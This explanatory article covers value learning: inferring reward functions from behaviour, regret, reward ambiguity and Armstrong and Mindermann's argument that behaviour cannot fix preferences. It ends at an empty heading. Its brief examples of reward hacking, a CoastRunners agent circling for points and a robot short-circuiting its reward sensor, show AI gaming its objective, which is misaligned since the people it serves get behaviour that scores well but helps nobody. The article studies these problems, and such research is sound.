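# Preference ambiguity and regret in learning values for AI systems

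## How AI systems infer what people want

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence, usually their behaviour or feedback, instead of giving it a goal written by a programmer. The evidence rarely points to a single answer, because several quite different sets of preferences can fit everything a person has done. A system that acts on the wrong set leaves that person worse off, and researchers measure this loss as regret, defined exactly below. Machine learning researchers disagree about whether and how the ambiguity can be removed, and econometricians have worked on a closely related question since the 1990s.

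Some goals are easy to write down. In chess, a win can count as one point, a loss as minus one and a draw as zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The goal would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear what that formula should be, and a rough version often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anybody. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

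### Why learn a reward function instead of copying people

Copying people also avoids the need to write down a goal, and for some purposes it is enough. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the system receives a list of situations with the action a person took in each, and training adjusts it to make those actions as probable as possible. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that a system with only a fixed set of demonstrations can do little beyond what those demonstrations cover. In a driving example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned driver repeats the expert's turns, while a system that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply that preference on other roads.

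The second reason is that imitation can at best match human performance, as Rohin Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), whereas a system that knows what people care about could pursue it better than they do.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation and action a number for how much the person values it. The method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward function is given and an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic against distance, hills and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to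 24%.

### The basic terms, on a walk home

Suppose Maya walks home from her office every evening. She can take the direct road or a longer route that passes a bakery next door to her house. If she takes the longer route, she can buy a pastry or keep walking.

A state is a situation Maya can be in: at the office, at the bakery, at home. An action is something she can do there. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, a rule for where each action leads, possibly with some chance involved, a starting state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Maya's walk is short, so the calculations here don't include the discount.

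Suppose her reward function assigns −1 to the direct road, for a short walk in the cold, and −2 to the bakery route, for a longer one. Buying the pastry and going in next door is worth 3, while walking past the bakery is worth 0.

A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in every state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Going round and buying has a value of −2 + 3 = 1. The direct road has a value of −1, and going round without buying has −2. Regret is then a subtraction:

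regret = value of the best available policy − value of the policy actually followed

Both values are calculated using the true reward function. If a navigation app sends Maya down the direct road, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. The app cannot calculate this regret because it does not know the true reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns Maya's reward function into her behaviour, including her skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair is one candidate explanation of her, and it is compatible if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the policy she follows. Some compatible pairs are degenerate. For example, a planner that sends Maya to the bakery whatever her reward function is, paired with a reward function of zero everywhere, fits her behaviour perfectly but gives the app no information about what she wants.

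The same terms apply to a chatbot. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. The next state is trivial to determine, since each action just adds to the end of the text. Only the reward is missing, and developers have to build it from human data.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the Boltzmann formula

Data about what people want usually comes in one of two forms. Demonstrations are records of what people do, such as the walks someone takes over a month. Comparisons are choices between two examples, such as which of two possible walks someone prefers. Comparisons help when people can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it themselves. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained an agent on that function while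 collecting more choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers also use this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

People are inconsistent, and any method has to allow for it. On some evenings Maya will take the direct road for no reason an observer can see. The usual allowance is Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people choose better options more often, with random errors that grow rarer as the stakes rise. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the formula is

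P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

The number β measures how reliable the chooser is. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never errs. If β is 1, Maya chooses the bakery walk with its pastry (value 1) over the direct road (value −1) with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−1)), which is about 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37), or 88% of evenings. If the pastry were worth 6 instead of 3, she would choose the bakery walk on more than 99% of evenings.

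Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption lowers Maya's 88% to 84% and caps the probability at 95%, however good the pastry is.

Errors are useful because they show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If Maya always picked the bakery walk, an observer would learn only that she ranks it higher. If she picks it 88% of the time, an observer who knows β can use the formula to work out that she values it 2 points more than the alternative. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of every length determine the reward of every step that can possibly occur,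 while error-free comparisons narrow the rewards down less. They also warn that this result depends heavily on the errors having exactly the Boltzmann form. Real people's errors rarely do. Using a wrong model of how people choose is called misspecification.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

The feasible set consists of all the reward functions that fit the available evidence equally well. When the set contains more than one function, the reward function is only partially identifiable, and sometimes no amount of further data of the same kind will shrink the set. How much this matters depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

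Part of the ambiguity is a matter of units. Multiplying all of Maya's rewards by 100 leaves her best policy unchanged (under Boltzmann rationality, β has to shrink by the same factor). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. Adding a constant to every state's reward also changes nothing in their setting, where the agent collects rewards forever, but on a walk that ends, a bonus for each step would favour the longer route. They treat the reward lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same preferences. They also set aside the reward function that is constant everywhere, which no experiment can rule out because it makes every policy optimal. Apart from that special case, this kind of ambiguity doesn't affect what an app does for Maya.

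Watching Maya in a single environment leaves her preferences much more ambiguous. If she plans flawlessly and buys a pastry every evening, any pastry value above 1 point would explain her behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb can select the wrong reward function. Amin and Singh propose changing the environment instead. If roadworks add three blocks to the bakery route, each subtracting 1 point, and Maya switches to the direct road, the pastry must be worth less than 4 points to her.

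Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always heads for a square x and may or may not also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. They prove that an experimenter who could build any environment could recover the whole reward function to any chosen precision, up to units and a constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Nobody can rearrange a person's life like this, and Amin and Singh themselves call the idea unrealistic. Some variety is still necessary, however. In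 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues (2022) conclude that, in their setting, identifying the reward requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments.

Reward shaping shows how far apart two reward functions can be while fitting the same behaviour. Assign every state an arbitrary number, its potential, written Φ. Then add to the reward of each step the potential of the state it leads to, and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

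new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for Maya. Give the bakery a potential of 10, and the office and home 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office: take the direct road | −1 | −1 |
| Office: take the bakery way | −2 | 8 |
| Bakery: buy a pastry, go home | 3 | −7 |
| Bakery: walk past, go home | 0 | −10 |

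The totals for the three possible walks are −1, 1 and −2 in both columns, so both give the same best policy and the same error rates for a Boltzmann-rational Maya. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping of this form always preserves the best policy, and that no other addition is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment. The right-hand column is still an absurd description of Maya, because it implies that she loves arriving at the bakery and suffers when she buys a pastry there. She could reveal the error by comparing single legs of the walk, but not by comparing whole walks from the office.

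The harm comes when the streets change. Suppose a diversion now takes people on the bakery route straight to Maya's door, bypassing the bakery. By the original numbers, she should take the direct road, which scores −1 against −2 for the bakery route. An app that has attached the shaped numbers to her actions still gives the bakery route 8 points, so it sends her on a longer walk with no pastry, for a regret of 1. Recomputing the shaping term for the new destination would fix this, but the app cannot tell which part of the 8 is shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Wherever the probabilities of where an action leads differ between the old and new environments, many kinds of data, including demonstrations, can leave the learned reward completely unconstrained.

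Unknown irrationality is worse, because new environments may not help. Suppose the observer watches Maya in every possible arrangement of streets, and the only change is that it no longer assumes she plans well. A pastry might be worth 3 to her, or it might be worth −2 because it spoils her dinner, with a craving that adds 5 points to every pastry at the moment she decides. Either way she acts as if it were worth 3 in every arrangement, so both planner-reward pairs are compatible with all her behaviour. If the craving also affects her answers to comparison questions, those answers will not distinguish the two explanations either. Yet the right way to help her is opposite in the two cases. If the craving is real, the direct road is best at −1, the walk with the pastry is worth −4, and an app that steers her to the bakery causes a regret of 3. If there is no craving, an app that keeps her away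 from the bakery causes a regret of 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann added this kind of ambiguity to the list. They prove that, without assumptions about the planner, any given policy is compatible with every reward function. Choosing between the two stories about Maya requires a normative assumption, such as that cravings do not count as wants. No system could learn that assumption from her behaviour, because both stories predict the same behaviour.

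### Regret and expressed regret

Suppose that Maya finishes her pastry and sighs that she should have gone straight home. This is expressed regret, a person's own statement or feeling that something went wrong, and it can differ from regret in the technical sense. If the pastry is worth 3 to her, she followed the best policy and her regret is zero, despite the sigh. If it is worth −2, her regret is 3 points every evening, even in a week when she never complains. The sigh is evidence of the pastry's value to her, possibly good evidence, but it is also a product of her planner, and someone who overrates pastries before dinner may overrate guilt after it.

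### The positions in dispute

Armstrong and Mindermann hold that a system cannot work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, however much of it the system sees. An obvious reply is that the system can choose the simplest explanation of the behaviour, since scientists routinely prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Other researchers expect better models of human error to resolve enough of the ambiguity for practical purposes. Others think people have to supply the missing value judgements themselves, by stating which of their choices count as mistakes. Some propose that a system act well without resolving the ambiguity, for example by minimax regret, choosing the policy whose worst regret, over all the reward functions still possible, is smallest.

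## The view that behaviour cannot settle what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by giving the AI system the person's whole policy, including what they would do in states they will never reach, and a description of how the environment works. No real system could collect this much information. The system can already predict every action, so more observation would add nothing. It must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and any ambiguity in that split cannot come from a shortage of data.

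In their notation, a reward function R takes values from −1 to 1. (Dividing Maya's numbers by 3 fits them to this range and changes only the units.) A planner p turns R into a policy p(R), and the pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann place no other restriction on planners, so a planner can maximise reward, make mistakes, or ignore the reward function altogether. Most of the argument depends on this freedom.

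### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The main claim of their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this the indifferent planner and describe the proof as trivial. The theorem also covers a system that starts from a planner instead of a reward function. If that planner can produce π, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour can therefore rule out planners that never produce π, but it cannot rule out any reward function.

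Behaviour can still rule out combinations, such as flawless planning together with a pastry worth less than 1 point to Maya.

In Maya's case, the result doesn't depend on the indifferent planner, which is an absurd model of a person. Suppose a pastry is really worth v points to her. If v is below 3, a craving that adds 3 − v points when she decides produces exactly the behaviour she shows. If v is above 3, a reluctance that subtracts v − 3 points, perhaps from guilt, produces the same behaviour. Both are ordinary human failings, and neither is needed if v is exactly 3, so her behaviour is consistent with every value of v.

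Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a toy case in which an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Three different accounts of the agent predict these same presses. The agent may want to press the first button, with the switch working like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second button, with the switch freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button the agent enjoys, in which case the agent is fully rational throughout.

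### How much regret a wrong guess can cause

Theorem 1 would matter little if all the compatible reward functions recommended similar policies, because the system could then pick any of them and do little harm. To show that the harm can be large, Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The robot cannot tell whether the shower really is that good or the reading is false. If it bakes cakes instead, the cake readings might be the false ones.

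Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a true reward of r in one world becomes 1 − r in the other, while the sensor's errors change so that all the readings stay the same. The robot receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. Therefore, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy available.

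Armstrong and Mindermann put the person's flawed policy in the place of the faulty sensor. The version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 cites the bound without repeating the proof. An earlier version, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, contains a proof for their own setting. The system watches the person in one environment and then acts in another, which has the same states and actions but possibly different consequences. Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward function R in the second environment, and V*(R) for the value of the best policy there. The regret of π under R is V*(R) − V(π, R), and its worst-case regret is the largest such number over all reward functions. The bound is

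worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

and the proof goes as follows.

1. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every value, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). The best policy under −R is therefore the worst policy under R, and its value under R is −V*(−R).
2. The largest regret possible under R is the best value minus the worst value, which comes to V*(R) + V*(−R). Call this the spread of R.
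3. Choose the reward function with the greatest spread and call it Rmax. Its spread equals the worst-case regret of the worst policy.
4. Take any policy π and compare its value under Rmax with the midpoint between the best and worst values. If π is below the midpoint, its regret under Rmax is more than half the spread.
5. If π is at the midpoint or above it, suppose that the true reward function is −Rmax. The worst value has now become the best one, and π misses it by at least half the spread.

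A choice among three actions illustrates the bound. One possible reward function assigns 1 to action A, −1 to action B and 0 to action C, but the true reward function may be this one or its negative.

| Action | Regret if the rewards are as listed | Regret if every sign is reversed | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The spread is 2, so by the bound no action can guarantee a regret below 1. Action C has a worst-case regret of exactly 1. Tossing a fair coin between A and B does equally well on average. Action A is the best choice if the system has the sign right and the worst if it has the sign wrong.

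The worst-case regret is at least half the maximum and can be higher. Action C looks safe here only because the example allows just two reward functions. If each action could give any reward from −1 to 1, C might give −1 while A gives 1, and choosing C would then cause a regret of 2. The system's best strategy would be to choose among the three actions at random with equal probability, which has a worst-case expected regret of 4/3.

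By Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with the person's policy, so watching the person doesn't remove Rmax or −Rmax from the feasible set. The bound still holds after the system has learned everything about the person's behaviour.

The bound describes only the worst case, though, which may be unlikely. Suppose the system in the three-action example had good grounds for thinking it 90% likely that the signs are as listed. Action A would then have an expected regret of 0.2, against 1 for action C, and few people would choose C. Armstrong and Mindermann deny that behaviour alone could justify the 90% figure. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if every kind of sensor error is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward. They therefore state what they assume the connection to be. For example, they assume that the designers have guaranteed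 correct readings in some states and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. They prove that even then, agents that reason carefully about possible corruption can suffer close to the maximum regret. Richer data or some deliberate randomness in the agent's choices can help.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible explanation

Theorem 1 is one of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method can learn from data without some further assumption. These theorems rarely cause problems in practice. As the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* explains, learning works because not all functions are equally likely, and the most common extra assumption is Ockham's razor, which says to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong thought at first that this might work for preferences too.

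He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can output a thousand zeros, but a program that outputs the results of a thousand coin tosses usually has to list them.

Three degenerate pairs have short programs. They involve a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state, and an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest.

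| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Maya | What an app relying on it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks by rote | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for any alternative | She never makes a mistake | Send her wherever she already goes |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for any alternative | She always does what she least wants | Send her down the direct road |

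All three explanations predict every step Maya takes. Acting on the greedy explanation harms her if the craving is real, and acting on the anti-greedy one harms her if it isn't.

These pairs are simple because any compatible pair already contains the policy. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy likewise needs only a short addition to become a program for the greedy pair. The reward function runs the policy program and returns 1 if the output matches the action being scored and 0 otherwise, and the planner loops through the actions to find the highest score. The earlier version of the paper gives pseudocode for all three pairs, each a few lines long.

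Program length depends on the programming language, which weakens any argument from simplicity. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Maya is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and defining a "reasonable" language is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore set their own condition. They list a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both, that any sensible language should express briefly. Combinations of these operations convert any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negation. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits.

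It follows almost immediately that, in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). The proof is to take the simplest compatible pair, whichever it is, and convert it into each degenerate pair.

Proposition 8 concerns the negation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Pairing −p with −R cancels the two minus signs:

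(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the sensible pair is compatible with the behaviour, so is its negation, and their complexities differ by at most c bits. Negating a pair adds at most c bits, and negating it again restores the original, so negation cannot reduce the complexity by more than c bits either.

Negating the explanation in which Maya plans well and a pastry is worth 3 makes the direct road worth 1, the long way worth 2 and the pastry worth −3. It also gives Maya a planner that reliably picks whatever is worst for her. An app relying on the negation would send her the long way and past the bakery without a pastry. By the original numbers, this is the worst of the three walks, with a regret of 3.

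This result is harder to dismiss than the three degenerate pairs, because the negated explanation keeps all the psychological detail of the sensible one and gets only the sign wrong. It applies even if the sensible explanation is the simplest of all. However, explanations of "comparable" complexity can still differ by up to c bits. A prior that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit would favour the shorter of the two by a factor of up to 2^c, which is about a thousand if c is 10. Proposition 8 doesn't establish which of them is shorter. For a planner that searches for the highest score, negation can require only searching for the lowest score instead, so the answer may depend on arbitrary features of the description language.

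### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The greedy pair is slow because the planner has to check every action to find the best one, and each check runs the whole policy again. A measure of complexity that counted running time might therefore penalise it.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that count running time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length, and the other adds the running time itself. The indifferent planner avoids any penalty because it ignores the reward function and takes about as long to run as the policy. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, they also assume that a planner can read the reward function's source code, not just evaluate the function. The planner can then detect that a reward function was built from a policy, run that policy once and output the result. With this shortcut, all three pairs still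 have low complexity, though they only sketch the proof.

Limiting the complexity of just one component fails too. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but admit hybrids. For instance, Maya could be indifferent at the office and greedy at the bakery, with the complexity divided between the two components in any proportion.

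A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested something close to ruling out the absurd reward functions by hand. He had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this one observation was enough to discard most of them. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he replied that many other wrong reward functions are also simpler than the sensible one, and that by the time programmers have excluded them all, they have in effect written the sensible one themselves. The commenter was not persuaded and thought that a few tests on a large set of examples might be good enough. They left the question unresolved, since neither had a worked-out set of constraints to test.

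Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of the argument, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly carry over to regularisation, which machine learning engineers use in practice to penalise complicated models. Shah regards the proof as suggestive evidence that regularisation would fail as well.

### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann believe that a sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. They call this Conjecture 9 and argue for it without proving it. It doesn't follow from Propositions 7 and 8, which would both hold even if the sensible explanation were the simplest one available and the degenerate pairs were a few bits more complex.

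Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify something the policy leaves out: which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. The earlier version of the paper uses a function B to measure part of this. In each state, B compares the immediate reward of the action the person takes with the highest immediate reward on offer:

B(state) = R(state, action taken) − highest R(state, any action)

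For Maya, the results are these.

| Explanation | B at the office | B at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| She plans well and a pastry is worth 3 | −1 | 0 |
| She has a craving and a pastry is worth −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | −1 |

For each degenerate pair, B is the same number everywhere, so describing it takes almost no space. For the sensible explanations, B varies from state to state, even when Maya plans flawlessly, because a good planner accepts a longer walk now in return for a pastry later. For a real person, B would reflect all the foresight and mistakes in a lifetime of decisions.

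The earlier version turns this into a conditional theorem. Let C be a small constant that covers routine programming steps. If describing the policy together with B takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, then the sensible pair is more complex than all three degenerate pairs. The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on the premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann note would fail if there were a simple way to compute B from the policy.

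The case for the conjecture therefore rests on examples in which preferences are hard to distinguish from mistakes. One is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale might follow. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For every type of product, students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest.

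The same students ranked the products consistently, with over 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. Their policy includes paying more for better wine and paying more after seeing a higher number. Most people would call the first a preference and the second a bias, but both appear in the bids as higher prices. A sensible planner-reward pair has to assign one to the reward function and the other to the planner, and has to sort every influence on every choice in this way. It also has to give the keyboard a value, although Ariely and colleagues think the students either had no such value in mind or could not retrieve it.

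People agree about what the mistake is in anchoring, but even specialists disagree about what mistake, if any, people make in the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais presented in the early 1950s. In a standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

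The two choices differ only in 89% of cases, which pay $1 million under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage held that an outcome people get either way should not affect what they choose. When Allais put such questions to him in 1952, Savage broke his own rule, and on reflection he decided that he had made an error. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whichever pattern they had chosen, then had them choose again. Breaking Savage's rule was still the most common pattern. Whoever writes a planner-reward pair for someone who breaks the rule has to decide whether the pull of certainty is something the person values or a flaw in how they choose.

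Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is based on cultural variation. If societies differ over what counts as a reasonable choice, a sensible explanation has to specify whose standards it follows, which is detail a degenerate pair doesn't need.

These examples make it plausible that no short formula separates biases from preferences, but they are weaker evidence about program length. Even if people struggle to state the distinction and disagree about where it lies, the program that generates their behaviour might still encode it compactly. The main objections to the conjecture start from this possibility.

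### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to a problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be the case, so some premise about what ought to be has to be added. In the comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward function is the "ought". The added premise is the assumption about the planner, because it specifies how the person's values affect their behaviour.

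They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, a system needs the probability of π given R. This is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The first factor is easy to compute because it is 1 if the planner p turns R into π and 0 otherwise. The second factor is how likely each planner was before the system saw anything. The sum can't be calculated without this probability, and observing more of the person's actions doesn't supply it.

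The comparison is imperfect because Hume's "ought" covers moral duties, while what Maya wants from a pastry might be a plain fact about her. Armstrong and Mindermann need only the shared logical structure, in which the premises leave out what the conclusion is about. Theorem 1 covers only her behaviour, so if her wants are facts about her brain, some other kind of evidence might reveal them.

### What a system can still learn

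The result does not limit how well a system can predict people. Every compatible pair gives the same predictions, and the argument begins with a system that already predicts perfectly. An app using any of the degenerate pairs could forecast Maya's route every evening without error. The choice of pair matters only when the app has to advise her or act for her, because then its decisions depend on the reward function.

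*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* illustrates the difference with clickbait, which it defines roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. A website can learn from its records alone which headlines attract clicks, but not which clicks people would rather not have made, so programmers who label examples of clickbait add their own assumptions. This often works because people make very similar assumptions to get round the theorem, which also applies to their guesses about each other.

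The theorem also does not stop a system from inferring preferences once somebody has narrowed down the planners. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already done this with simulated people choosing between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. They allowed six planners, which differed in whether the person knew which restaurants were open and how well they foresaw their own temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the method performs decently, and attribute this to the short list, which contains no planner that works against the person's own interests. Even so, some conclusions took the form "either this person's choices are very noisy or they fail to foresee temptation", which narrows down the combination of planner and reward function without determining either.

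How far researchers can legitimately narrow the possibilities depends on what a preference is. After a talk by Armstrong, Daniel Filan suggested that people have a richer notion of preference than the formal model does, in which, for example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer notion. He had tried adding one loose assumption about how knowledge and preferences feed into action, and found that it excluded a huge number of possibilities but still left far too many.

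Recent theoretical work makes its assumptions about the planner explicit. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer watching an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. They assume either that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero or that its behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality over time. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees on how well certain methods recover the agent's reward function, and in other cases they prove that no such guarantee is possible.

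## The view that simplicity can settle it

Conjecture 9 is that a sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Under a rival hypothesis, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the intended planner-reward pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. He doubts that it is true, but he argues that Armstrong and Mindermann have given almost no reason to reject it.

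The hypothesis is compatible with all of the proofs. Each degenerate pair contains a program for the policy, and the proofs don't specify how that program works. If the shortest such program runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, then every degenerate pair consists of the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are then almost as short as the sensible pair, as Proposition 7 requires, but a search that starts with the shortest explanations still finds the sensible pair first.

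### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo also argues that the same reasoning would discredit Ockham's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it has degenerate solutions too. In one, C is an empty void and L is a law that the events in E then happen. In another, C is E itself and L does nothing. Both solutions can use the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the best explanation. Yet many people remain confident that physicists could in principle use simplicity to find the laws of nature.

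Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy. With unlimited data and computing power they could finish that job, but somebody would still have to decide how to split a policy into planner and reward. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need to split laws from conditions, to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. To ask whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch, they change the conditions and keep the laws fixed. Under the void explanation, E happens whatever the conditions are, so posting the codes would not have led to a launch.

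Two commenters found weaknesses in this parallel. One pointed out that a good predictor can answer the launch-code question without any split if someone feeds it a video of the codes going online and asks what comes next. The other noted that the laws of physics turn each moment into the next, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of their inputs and outputs. A planner, however, turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and anyone watching Maya sees only one policy, produced by one reward function. This difference seriously weakens the support from physics, though the hypothesis could be true without that support.

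### More information without more complexity

Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to quantify every bias, and even account for why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Kokotajlo agrees that this makes the explanation long. But a brain is a huge, messy network, so any program that reproduces its behaviour will be long, and the sensible explanation can still be the shortest available.

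Kokotajlo calls it a fallacy to infer that the sensible pair is more complex than the policy because the pair contains more information. If the shortest program that prints the first million digits of π uses a general formula for π, it also determines the later digits, which don't follow from the first million alone. The program then contains more information than its output, but it is no more complex, because the complexity of the digits is by definition the length of that program. Likewise, if the shortest program for Maya's policy runs a planner on a reward function, it already contains the distinction between her mistakes and her wants. Specifying the pair takes only a few more bits, to mark where the planner ends and the reward function begins.

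Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks into a photograph, and another unpacks into the same photograph and a detailed map. Unless the photograph gives some simple way to derive the map, the file with the map must be larger. The photograph stands for the policy, and the map stands for the record of the person's biases. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since under his hypothesis the map is simple to derive. Armstrong accepted that a simple derivation might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

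He also gave a way to measure the gap. Suppose n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the biases. Picking out the right one then takes log₂(n) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand programs and 20 for a million. Nobody can count these programs for a human, and no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

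The remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract someone's preferences. Kokotajlo notes that physicists haven't finished their work either, and that they don't search by testing every combination of laws and initial conditions in order of length. The past failure is also weak evidence because no philosopher or economist has ever had a complete human policy to work from.

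### Why the split feels simple

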